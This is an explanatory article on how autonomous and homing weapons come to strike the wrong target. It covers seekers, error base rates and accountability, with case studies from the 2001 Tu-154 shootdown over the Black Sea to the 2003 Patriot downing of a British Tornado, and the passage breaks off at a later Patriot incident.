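# Autonomous weapons that strike the wrong target in testing, and how developers are held to account

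## How a weapon finds its target, and who stands behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find and attack a target by itself once someone has switched it on. Examples include sea mines that release a torpedo when a submarine passes, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and drones that circle over an area until their sensors pick up a radar station. Some of these are decades old. A failure can lead to an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. Engineers look for such faults first in developmental tests, while the design can still change, and then in operational tests, in which typical users handle the finished weapon under realistic conditions. Tests often involve live sensors and live explosives, so a weapon can hit the wrong object there too. The consequences for the company that built the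 weapon and the state that ordered it depend largely on what went wrong.

Most definitions start from the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), which describes an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) find much the same idea in definitions from the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and in the wording for lethal systems that a UN expert group agreed in 2026. They think it is too broad for most purposes because it includes landmines. Narrower definitions can exclude too much. The British defence ministry once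 reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it owned none.

Lundgren and Wood also point to a gap in defining an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets. Read strictly, this definition covers only weapons in working order, so a rule built on it would stop applying when a weapon malfunctioned. They close the gap by adding the words "if properly functioning".

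### The steps of an engagement

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain or the detect-to-engage sequence. Detecting means registering something that stands out from the background. Tracking means linking successive detections as one moving object. Classifying means assigning that object to a type, such as tank, truck or decoy. Selecting means choosing it, from everything in view, as the thing to attack. Engaging means firing at it or, for a missile already in the air, steering into it and detonating.

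Engineers can automate all five, but the American scheme classifies a weapon by who selects the target. DoD calls a weapon semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose the individual target or the specific group of targets, even if the machine detects, tracks and classifies on its own, ranks the candidates, times the shot and steers to impact. "That column of tanks" counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A weapon that also selects its targets is autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it.

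In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised a person. Another 49 could engage targets with no person directly involved, mostly to protect ships, bases and vehicles from projectiles that arrive too fast for people to react. They could not determine the human role in 31 more, and the remaining 24 were unarmed, with one uncertain exception. The count excludes torpedoes, cruise missiles and other individual munitions, the class of weapon with the longest history of homing on targets.

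In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly carry out the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, even when its radio link is jammed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) attributes this description to Ukrainian intelligence. The article also describes the Altius, a drone built by the American company Anduril that can complete a mission with a human only supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, however, that an operator must still approve each attack. "Autonomous" can therefore describe a weapon's setting as well as the weapon itself, so an investigator has to establish which mode was on.

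### What a seeker follows

A weapon's seeker is the sensor and processing that find a target and steer towards it. Lock-on is when the seeker settles on one object and begins to follow it. The seeker follows a physical signal, and other objects may give off or reflect a similar one.

The first mass-produced American weapon of this kind was the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that entered combat in May 1943, according to Work (2021) in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Microphones around its middle picked up the noise of a German submarine, and the torpedo steered towards it. Heat-seeking missiles steer towards infrared radiation, chiefly from engines. They emit no signal, so the target gets no warning, but a burning flare can draw them off.

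In semi-active radar homing, the launcher or a partner nearby points a radar beam at the target and the missile follows the reflection. Palumbo (2010) notes that the source of the beam is then largely responsible for target selection, so an inquiry into a wrong hit should begin with whoever, or whatever, aimed the beam. Laser guidance can work the same way. An active radar seeker carries its own transmitter, which adds cost and weight, but the missile needs no outside help once locked on. The antenna has to be small to fit inside the missile and therefore gives a coarse picture, so active homing suits large objects such as ships.

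Other weapons home in on the target's radar emissions. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area its operators set in advance, switches on a receiver, searches for radar transmitters and dives into one.

Target recognition software assigns a detected object to a class. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it has mostly worked since the 1970s by checking the object's signature against a library of templates and rejecting whatever does not match. Tanks are matched by shape and height, and submarines by sound. Image recognition compares a picture of the object with stored examples. For Norway's Naval Strike Missile, operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, which are compared with the image from the missile's infrared camera. Boulanin and Verbruggen report the manufacturer's own claim that the chance of an attack on a civilian ship is close to zero,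 but this claim concerns large objects against open water. In bad weather or against a cluttered background, the rate of false detections rises steeply.

When the seeker locks on matters as much as the signal it uses. With lock-on before launch, the seeker locks on to the target while the weapon is still on its rail, and a person can check what it has locked on to. With lock-on after launch, the weapon flies towards a place and its seeker switches on when it gets there. The space the seeker then covers is its "acquisition basket". DoD classes such weapons as semi-autonomous if users follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the basket. The protection depends on those procedures, because the operator's original choice of a warship does nothing to keep the seeker off a ferry that sails into the basket during the flight.

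The basket a weapon has to search also grows with delay. If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s found nothing at the expected spot, it began a radar search over all the water the target could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large and can contain many more innocent ships.

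### Five ways to fail

A weapon that hits the wrong thing has not necessarily mistaken it for the right thing. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Target recognition assigns an object to the wrong class | Software labels a school bus as a missile launcher, and the drone dives on it |
| Wrong lock-on | The seeker settles on an object other than the intended one | A heat-seeking missile fired at a target drone turns towards the jet filming the test |
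| Unintended launch | The weapon fires although nobody meant it to | A stray voltage ignites a rocket motor during a check on the ground |
| Miss | The weapon pursues the right target and fails to hit it | A missile tracks the correct barge, a fin jams, and it lands 200 metres short |
| Loss of control | The operators can no longer steer or stop the weapon | A drone boat loses its radio link and runs on past the edge of the test area |

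Only wrong classification and wrong lock-on are misidentifications. A simple heat-seeker can make only the second error, because it does not sort targets into classes. It cannot label a jet as a drone, but it can follow the wrong source of heat. Most reported test failures are misses, unintended launches or losses of control, which reveal little about whether a machine can tell a tank from a truck. If the missile with the jammed fin had come down on a fishing boat, the press would have reported that a weapon struck the wrong target, although the failure would still have been a miss.

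People misidentify targets too. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who favours more autonomy, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributes about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. If an operator picks the wrong vehicle and the missile hits it, the seeker has still worked correctly.

### Why a small error rate can mean mostly wrong hits

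Suppose that a weapon searches an area that holds 2 real targets and 500 look-alikes: lorries, tractors, burnt-out hulks. The software detects 95% of real targets. Its false alarm rate is 1%, which means that it accepts one look-alike in a hundred as a target. If the system attacks everything it accepts, the expected numbers are:

- correct engagements: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- wrong engagements: 500 × 0.01 = 5
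- wrong share: 5 ÷ (5 + 1.9) ≈ 72%

So nearly three in four engagements are wrong, even though the software correctly rejects 99% of the look-alikes. A single drone that attacks the first object it accepts as a target does hardly better. If it encounters the objects in random order, it attacks the wrong one about seven times in ten.

Even detecting every real target would only lower the share of wrong engagements to 71%, because the errors come from the 500 non-targets. To lower that share to one in ten, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.04%, roughly twenty-four times lower. If the two real targets have driven away before the weapon arrives, it would still be expected to make 5 engagements, all of them wrong.

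A weapon's error rate depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. In the original search area, 72% of the weapon's engagements are wrong. Doubling the area, with twice the look-alikes and the same two targets, raises that share to 84%. On a test field with 2 targets and 10 look-alikes, the same weapon with the same software makes 1.9 correct engagements for every 0.1 wrong ones, so only 5% are wrong.

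American officials faced a version of this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but by Work's account the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the cancellation of this and similar programmes to a mix of cost, technical trouble and controversy over autonomous targeting. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, also selected its own targets. However, it was moored in deep water, its sonar logic excluded surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, so there was very little it could mistake for a Soviet submarine.

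### The parties to a test and the forms of accountability

A weapons test involves several parties, each of which can contribute to a failure in a different way. The developer, a company or state body, designs and builds the weapon or its targeting software. The programme office, inside the defence ministry or armed service, sets the requirements, pays the developer and accepts or rejects the product. The test authority plans the trials and judges the results. The range commander controls the land, water and airspace of the test and can halt it. The operator, who activates the weapon, may be one of the developer's engineers in an early trial or a serving soldier in a later one. The state orders the weapon, must check that its forces can use it lawfully, and answers to other states for the harm the weapon does.

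Accountability takes five main forms. Contractual accountability lets the buyer withhold payment, demand repairs or cancel the order. In civil proceedings, injured people or their families sue for compensation. In criminal proceedings, a prosecutor charges a person, or in some countries a company, with an offence such as falsifying test results. Administrative measures are imposed by the institutions involved. For example, a military service may dismiss a commander, or a ministry may bar a firm from new contracts. Under international accountability, one state answers to another, and may pay that state or the victims with or without admitting that it broke the law.

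One accident can lead to several forms of accountability at once. If an anti-ship missile under test locks on to a fishing boat, the developer may have built a seeker that cannot tell a trawler from a target barge, the range commander may have failed to clear the water, and the operator may have relied on a target position that was half an hour old. The boat's owner could sue while the navy disciplines its officer and the programme office sends the seeker back for redesign.

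Responsibility is harder to assign when the facts change after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks and attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible for the result.

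## Accident investigations: missiles that homed on the wrong object

Homing weapons have endangered their own side from the start. Germany's T5 torpedo, which entered service in 1943, steered towards the sound of propellers and could home on the submarine that fired it. Crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing so that the torpedo would not turn back towards them. The German navy may have lost one or two submarines this way the following winter. Such a loss would count as a wrong lock-on, but investigators have little evidence to work with when a submarine disappears with its whole crew.

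Later accidents left wreckage, recordings and witnesses. The worst of them during an exercise killed 78 people.

### The exercise off Crimea

On October 4, 2001, a Siberia Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was crossing the Black Sea at 11,100 metres on a charter flight from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, Russia. Ukrainian air defence units on the Crimean coast were firing live missiles at a target drone. One missile, a long-range S-200, exploded about 15 metres above the airliner. The cabin lost pressure, a fire broke out, and the plane fell into water about 2,000 metres deep. All 66 passengers and 12 crew died.

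The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-led body that investigates crashes for a group of former Soviet republics, concluded that Ukrainian forces had unintentionally shot down the plane. In its final statement, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network accident database, the committee identified the warhead, the missile type and the launch position near the town of Feodosia.

The target was a Tu-143 "Reis", a small unmanned jet 26 to 28 kilometres from the launcher. The airliner was flying much farther out in the same direction. *Ровно 25 лет назад под Феодосией разбился Ту-154 рейса Тель-Авив — Новосибирск* (Кафа, 2026), a local Crimean newspaper's summary of the committee's findings, gives the drone's distance and puts the hit 220 seconds after launch. *Analyzing S-200’s Range* (Ян, 2024) describes three Soviet test shots from 1986 in which missiles of the same family took 228 to 234 seconds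 to hit targets 293 to 300 kilometres away. At those average speeds, a missile would fly about 280 kilometres in 220 seconds, so the airliner was roughly ten times as far away as the drone.

### How semi-active homing works

The S-200 uses semi-active radar homing, with the beam coming from a radar on the ground. Kopp (2009), in *Almaz 5V21/28 / S-200VE Vega*, describes the sequence in detail:

1. The battery's engagement radar tracks one target and points a continuous beam at it.
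2. The seeker in the missile's nose tunes to the beam's frequency and locks on to the reflection while the missile is still on the launcher.
3. The missile takes off, flies unguided for less than a second, and then comes under the control of its autopilot.
4. An antenna in the nose receives the reflection, while another in the tail receives the beam directly from the ground. The direct signal serves as a reference that helps the seeker to pick out the weak reflection.
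5. The missile steers by proportional navigation. It turns at a rate proportional to the rate at which the direction to the target is changing. When that direction stops changing and the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on a collision course.
6. Near the target, a fuse that relies on the same reflected beam sets off the warhead, which throws out about 37,000 metal fragments.

For distant targets, the missile flies the middle part of its route at a fixed angle to save energy and starts proportional navigation later.

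After launch, nothing checks what the object is. The battery's command post has a friend-or-foe interrogator, which sends an aircraft a coded radio challenge and waits for the correct reply. The crew can use the result in deciding whether to fire, but the missile homes on the reflected beam regardless. Once the beam and the seeker were on the airliner, the fuse would work just as it would against a bomber.

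### When the lock-on went wrong

Witnesses and investigators disagree about when the airliner replaced the drone as the missile's target. The most detailed accounts are in *Интервью старшего следователя-криминалиста Южного следственного управления на транспорте Сергея Бойко*, a pair of newspaper interviews that Russia's Investigative Committee republished in 2016. One is with Sergei Balabanov, a former officer of Ukraine's security service who was in the command post during the firing. The other is with Sergei Boyko, who worked on the Russian criminal investigation. Both spoke two years after Russia annexed Crimea, to a newspaper that was keen to compare the crash with the loss of a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, so their claims about blame need some caution.

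According to Balabanov, the airliner was in the firing sector and moving at close to the drone's speed, and the ground radar picked it up and mistook it for the target. Within a week, Russian experts also believed that the radar had locked on to the wrong target, according to the CIA's *Ukraine* (2001), an intelligence brief dated October 10.

Boyko writes that the drone and the airliner coincided on the Ukrainian radar, and that the missile, already launched, then switched to the larger object. Flight International reported that Russian investigators had initially reached a similar conclusion, that the missile missed the drone and homed on the airliner.

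Simple physics puts a limit on Boyko's version. The strength of the echo at the seeker depends on the object's reflecting area, divided by the square of its distance from the radar and again by the square of its distance from the missile. At launch the missile is close to the radar, so the two distances are about the same:

- divisor for the drone: 27² × 27² ≈ 530,000
- divisor for the airliner: 280² × 280² ≈ 6.1 billion

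If the airliner and the drone had equal reflecting areas, the airliner's echo would have been more than 11,000 times weaker than the drone's. Even if the airliner reflected a hundred times as well, its echo would still have been over a hundred times weaker. Its size alone could hardly have drawn the seeker away while the drone was in front of the missile. The drone's echo had to disappear first, either because the missile had flown past the drone or because something else had destroyed it.

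A second missile may also have homed on the wrong object. *Адмирал о катастрофе Ту-154 2001 года* (Николаев, 2026) quotes Vladimir Komoyedov, who commanded Russia's Black Sea Fleet at the time, as saying that the Ukrainians assigned the same drone to an S-200 and a faster S-300. In his account, the S-300 arrived first and destroyed the drone, which left the S-200 without a target. Balabanov gives the reverse order, saying that the general in charge ordered the S-300 to fire only after the S-200 crew reported that guidance had failed.

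Whichever came first, the ground radar probably ended up following the airliner. The missile needed a radar reflection from its target until the final second, and an airliner covers about 55 kilometres in 220 seconds. Unless the plane was flying straight along the beam, the radar had to turn with it. If so, both the missile's seeker and the battery's radar locked on to the wrong target, and the crew may have made the same mistake.

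### The margins on the range

The organisers had closed the sea and air to a distance of 180 kilometres. Balabanov gives the missile's rated range as 255 kilometres and says that it could exceed 300. In his view, the radius of the danger area should have been at least twice the missile's range, or more than 500 kilometres. The planners had instead sized it for a shot at a nearby drone, which was adequate only if the missile went where they expected.

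Boyko adds that Ukraine sent notice of the firing only within its own territory, not to other countries. But the day after the crash, President Vladimir Putin said that all the necessary services had received advance notice. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that he was relying on what Ukraine had told Russia. A warning could have kept airliners off the route. Even without one, a wider closed area would have made the controllers deal with the traffic in it.

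Balabanov says that the crew asked for an order to destroy the missile, and that the general argued with them instead of giving it. Whether the crew could have destroyed it by radio is uncertain. Kopp describes an onboard self-destruct mechanism meant to keep an armed missile from reaching the ground after a near miss, but cites only "some sources" for the claim that the battery could trigger it. Komoyedov says an operator could simply have cut the high voltage once the missile had passed 50 kilometres without hitting anything. That would have turned off the beam whose reflection the missile was following, and the missile would have fallen into the sea.

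The missile's age may also have contributed. According to Balabanov, Ukraine's S-200 missiles had outlived their 20-year service life, and the army wanted to extend it by test firing them itself instead of paying specialists from the Russian factories. Balabanov's department had warned Kyiv several times before the exercise, partly because it considered the S-200 poorly suited to such a small target. None of this proves that the missile was defective, because a sound one would also have followed the airliner if the radar had pointed it there.

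### Nine days of denial

On the day of the crash, Ukraine's defence ministry said the direction and range of its missiles ruled out a hit. A Ukrainian navy official told the news agency AFP the opposite, according to RFE/RL (2001). President Leonid Kuchma assured Putin by telephone that a missile could not have caused the crash. The head of Ukraine's air defences then said the missile had come down 180 kilometres from the crash site, and the defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, told parliament that the range used in the exercise was too short to reach the plane. The CIA included both statements in its brief and accused Ukraine of stonewalling in the headline.

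The claim that the missile could not have flown that far had some basis. The estimated distance of 280 kilometres is more than the missile's rated range. The 1986 shots that went farther relied on altered tables in the fire-control computer, and a missile set up for a drone 27 kilometres away would not have used the energy-saving flight path. But the trials also showed that the missile could physically exceed its rated range, and the wreckage suggested a missile strike. Boyko says that the metal balls that tore the fuselage matched those of an S-200 warhead.

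On October 12 the Russian head of the investigating commission confirmed that a missile had hit the plane. Kuchma's security adviser, Yevhen Marchuk, said the cause could be an "unintentional hit by an S-200 missile", RFE/RL reported. Kuzmuk offered to resign the next day, and CBS News' *Ukraine* quotes him as conceding that "we know that we are related to it". Life.ru's *«Не надо делать трагедию»* (2026) reports that Kuchma said nobody should make a tragedy out of the event because mistakes happen everywhere.

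On October 24 Kuchma apologised to the families, accepted Kuzmuk's resignation and banned all missile launches until officials had checked the missiles and the launch procedures. He also set up a commission to tighten the safety rules for exercises, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Admits to Downing Russian Airliner* (2001). RFE/RL reported that he suspended other senior officers too. The air defence commander, Volodymyr Tkachov, also lost his post. Jamestown Foundation later dated his dismissal to November 13, a month after the date in its first report.

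These were administrative measures. They came within weeks, and they turned out to be the only penalties that any individual faced.

### Payment without liability

In November 2003 Ukraine agreed to pay the families of the Israeli victims, and it reached a similar agreement with Russia in December. Families were to receive $200,000 per victim. The payments were ex gratia, made without admitting legal liability, and the agreement with Israel stated that Ukraine was not legally responsible. Родина's *В России и Израиле вспоминают жертв крушения самолета, сбитого украинской ракетой* (2026) describes the Russian agreement in the same terms. By 2005 Ukraine had paid $15.6 million, or $200,000 for each of the 78 dead.

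Some relatives went to court instead. At a hearing in Kyiv in September 2002, the defence ministry demanded proof that the missile was Ukrainian, less than a year after its minister had resigned over the incident. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Another national disgrace* (2002) notes that the ministry had used the same arguments over a missile that hit a block of flats in the town of Brovary in 2000, and that the court in that case had rejected them.

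Four Israeli families had asked for $1.1 million each, and in August 2007 Kyiv's appeal court upheld a ruling against them. The court did not consider what had caused the crash. It agreed with the lower court that the Interstate Aviation Committee's evidence did not support the committee's conclusion. The Moscow Times headline, *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*, goes further than the judgment.

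The government's lawyer, Andriy Kozlov, had challenged that evidence point by point. The documents gave launch times that differed by up to a minute. Investigators had found no missile parts at the crash site, only metal balls of varying sizes, whereas the balls in an S-200 warhead are usually identical. According to some documents, the battery had lost control of the missile, but according to others, the battery's radar had followed the plane until the warhead went off.

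The last of these objections is weaker than it looks. A crew can lose control of an engagement while its radar keeps following the wrong aircraft, and this is how a semi-active missile hits the wrong target. Kopp's description of the warhead also allows for fragments of two weights, 3.5 or 2 grams, though Kopp does not say that a single warhead mixes them. The missing parts and the uncertain launch time are real gaps, but the evidence for the missile includes tapes of the crew's conversations and photographs of radar screens, which Balabanov's team says it seized at the range, as well as admissions by Ukrainian officials. On balance, the case for the missile is strong, even though it failed in court.

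Siberia Airlines, by now called S7, also failed to win compensation. It sued in 2004 for about $15.3 million for the loss of the aircraft. A Kyiv commercial court rejected the claim in September 2011, as Kyiv Post's *Kyiv court refuses to reimburse S7 Airlines* reported, and an appeal failed in May 2012. Interfax's *Top Ukrainian court rejects S7 airline's appeal against compensation ruling* (2012) reports that the airline lost its final appeal on December 11, 2012. The airline then decided not to take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

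The criminal case ended in much the same way. Russia handed its 21 volumes of files to Ukrainian prosecutors in December 2001. The Moscow Times' *Victims Families Call on Russia to Reopen Investigation* reported that relatives later wrote to Putin that giving the case to the country involved had been a mistake. UNIAN's *Ukraine again investigates into Tu-154 crash taken down by Ukrainian missile* reported that Ukrainian prosecutors revived the investigation at one point. Boyko said in 2016 that the case was still open and that nobody had been punished. Life.ru says Ukraine has since closed it.

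The relatives and the airline brought their claims against Ukraine's cabinet, defence ministry and treasury. There would have been little point in pursuing the missile's Soviet designers. Their seeker was built to follow whatever reflected the beam, and nothing in the accounts of the crash suggests that it did anything else. The people running the exercise decided where to fire, how much sea to close and when to switch off the beam.

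### Three accidents at sea

A missile with an active seeker carries its own radar transmitter, so it does not rely on a ground radar, but it can still home on an object that enters the danger area. On December 11, 1988, an American F/A-18 fighter fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile in an exercise near Kauai, Hawaii. The Indian-owned merchant ship *Jagvivek* had strayed into the range, and the Harpoon locked on to it instead of its target. The missile carried only a dummy warhead but killed one of the crew. The US Navy had issued a warning to shipping, but the *Jagvivek* had left port before receiving it.

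This was a clear case of a missile locking on to the wrong object. Its type of radar seeker detects a large object on open water, which could be a cargo ship as easily as a target. The dummy warhead reduced the harm. The exercise lacked a reliable check, just before firing, that the area was empty.

On July 1, 2016, the crew of a navy patrol vessel in harbour at Zuoying, in southern Taiwan, launched a live Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile while rehearsing for an inspection. The navy said that a petty officer had left the launch system in its combat setting instead of its training setting, with no supervisor present. The missile flew out to sea, homed on a fishing boat with its radar seeker and went through it without exploding. The captain died and three other people on board were injured.

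The failure was an unintended launch, although news reports concentrated on the boat. Nobody had chosen a target, so there was no correct one for the seeker to find. Similar cases include the Harpoon that a Danish frigate launched by accident in 1982 and the missiles that an American carrier fired into the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* in 1992. Disconnecting the missile from the console before the drill would have prevented the launch. Prosecutors charged three crew members over the death, so the people closest to the launch faced criminal proceedings, unlike those in the Flight 1812 case.

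The Iranian case is harder to classify. On May 10, 2020, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, an Iranian missile hit the *Konarak*, a support vessel of Iran's own navy, and killed 19 sailors. Iranian state television said that the ship had been putting out targets for other vessels to fire at and had stayed too close to one of them. If so, the missile's seeker probably had both the ship and the target in view and homed on the ship, possibly because a ship gives a stronger radar echo than a floating target. But the result would have been the same if the crew had aimed at the wrong vessel by mistake, and investigators could distinguish the two explanations only from the firing ship's records. In either case, the exercise lacked a rule that nobody fires until the vessel laying the targets reports that it is clear.

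### Why accidents do not give an error rate

Investigators with wreckage and honest records can reconstruct a single failure in detail, but they cannot determine how often a weapon fails that way, because they start from the accident and not from all the firings. The wreckage would look the same whether the weapon hit the wrong object once in 200 launches or once in 20,000.

The number of wrong hits is uncertain as well. When a seeker switches from its target to a patch of rough water or an empty barge, that is the same kind of error as the Harpoon's off Kauai, but the range staff may record it as a miss, and no outside body has a reason to investigate. Accidents become known when a person or a ship is in the way. The number of known accidents therefore depends on the traffic around a range as well as the quality of the seeker, and a weapon may have a clean record only because it was tested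 over empty ocean.

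## Accident investigations: automatic guns, air defences and lasers

The guns and interceptors that protect a ship or base fire at whatever is coming towards them, and in many places most of that traffic is friendly. Because they have only seconds to react, they run most of the engagement automatically while a person supervises. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, names the Phalanx ship gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

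How much harm a mistake does depends partly on how soon the supervisor can step in. Scharre explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that stepping in takes time because the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. The Phalanx gun of the 1990s fired up to 50 rounds a second. If a supervisor took two seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the gun, it could fire 100 rounds in that time.

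### Ship guns on automatic

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun, a ship's last defence against missiles and low-flying aircraft. Its radar tracks approaching objects but cannot distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. The captain of the American frigate *Stark* said in 1987 that his crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. A few days earlier, two Iraqi missiles had hit the ship and killed 37 sailors, and the Phalanx had not fired.

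On October 10, 1989, the cargo ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone in an exercise off the American east coast. By the usual account, the gun hit the drone, tracked it as it fell and fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. If that is right, the gun was shooting at the correct target with a ship in the line of fire, so the accident was closer to a miss than to a misidentification. Keeping other ships out of the line of fire, or blocking the gun from firing in their direction, would have prevented it.

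The 1991 accident is less clear. On February 25, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles from the battleship USS *Missouri*. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that draws missiles away from a ship, and the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. One pierced a thin bulkhead and passed through a guest cabin, but there were no casualties.

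The US Defense Department's account, GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, places the burst during a real Iraqi missile attack and attributes it to a malfunction, without identifying the fault. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate events. Before dawn, the Iraqi missile stayed out of the *Jarrett*'s range and the ship's gun did not fire. The burst came that afternoon, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. In this version there was no incoming missile, and the gun locked on to the chaff. This timeline is more detailed and probably better. The gun may not have been faulty, because the chaff cloud may have met its normal firing criteria.

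On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it during an exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), a Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem. But official investigators blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position.

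How much of the blame belongs to the people who planned the exercise depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. The target would therefore have passed any given point this long after the jet:

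- with 2.5 miles (about 4,000 metres) of cable: 4,000 ÷ 175 ≈ 23 seconds
- with 100 metres of cable: 100 ÷ 175 ≈ 0.6 seconds

With 23 seconds between them, a gunnery officer could have protected the jet by waiting for it to pass. With 0.6 seconds, no order could have come in time, and the aircrew's safety would have depended on whether the gun's radar could tell apart two objects flying almost together. In both cases the gun locked on to the wrong object, but only after a person had cleared it to fire. Japan apologised and temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises. Later versions of the Phalanx have cameras that let the operators see what the gun is pointing at.

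### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training ground. The gun swung away from its intended direction while firing and hit soldiers at the neighbouring guns. The South African military's inquiry reportedly found that a small pin had sheared and let the gun turn. Early press speculation had focused on the software, because the gun can aim under computer control, and writers on killer robots have cited the case ever since.

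A sheared pin would explain the swing without any software fault. Even if a computer contributed, nothing suggests that it selected the soldiers as targets. The crew lost control of where the gun was pointing. Whatever the cause, a solid stop on the mounting could have kept the barrels from turning towards the rest of the firing line.

### How Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

The Patriot cases involve true misidentification, and the evidence for them is much better. Patriot is an American air defence system whose batteries each have a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as an Army engineering psychologist. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

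One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the traffic is denser and harder to sort. The Army first fielded Patriot with guidance against using automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode because Patriot appeared to succeed against them in the 1991 Gulf War.

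In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American personnel.

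The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the absence of a friendly identification signal. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

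A reply to the identification challenge would have prevented the classification, but the battery received none. The aircraft's encrypted identification system, Mode 4, had passed a ground check before take-off. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, in which case the crew would not have known to follow the procedure for aircraft without identification. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted system, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either.

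The crew complied with the firing rules, which allowed them to shoot in self-defence at anything the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The board found that they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the difference matters because the crew might have been able to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute but not in 10 seconds. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

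The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and does not refer to how automated its weapons were. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

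### A missile track with no missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On April 2, a US Navy F/A-18 was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Register (2004) names its pilot as Nathan White.

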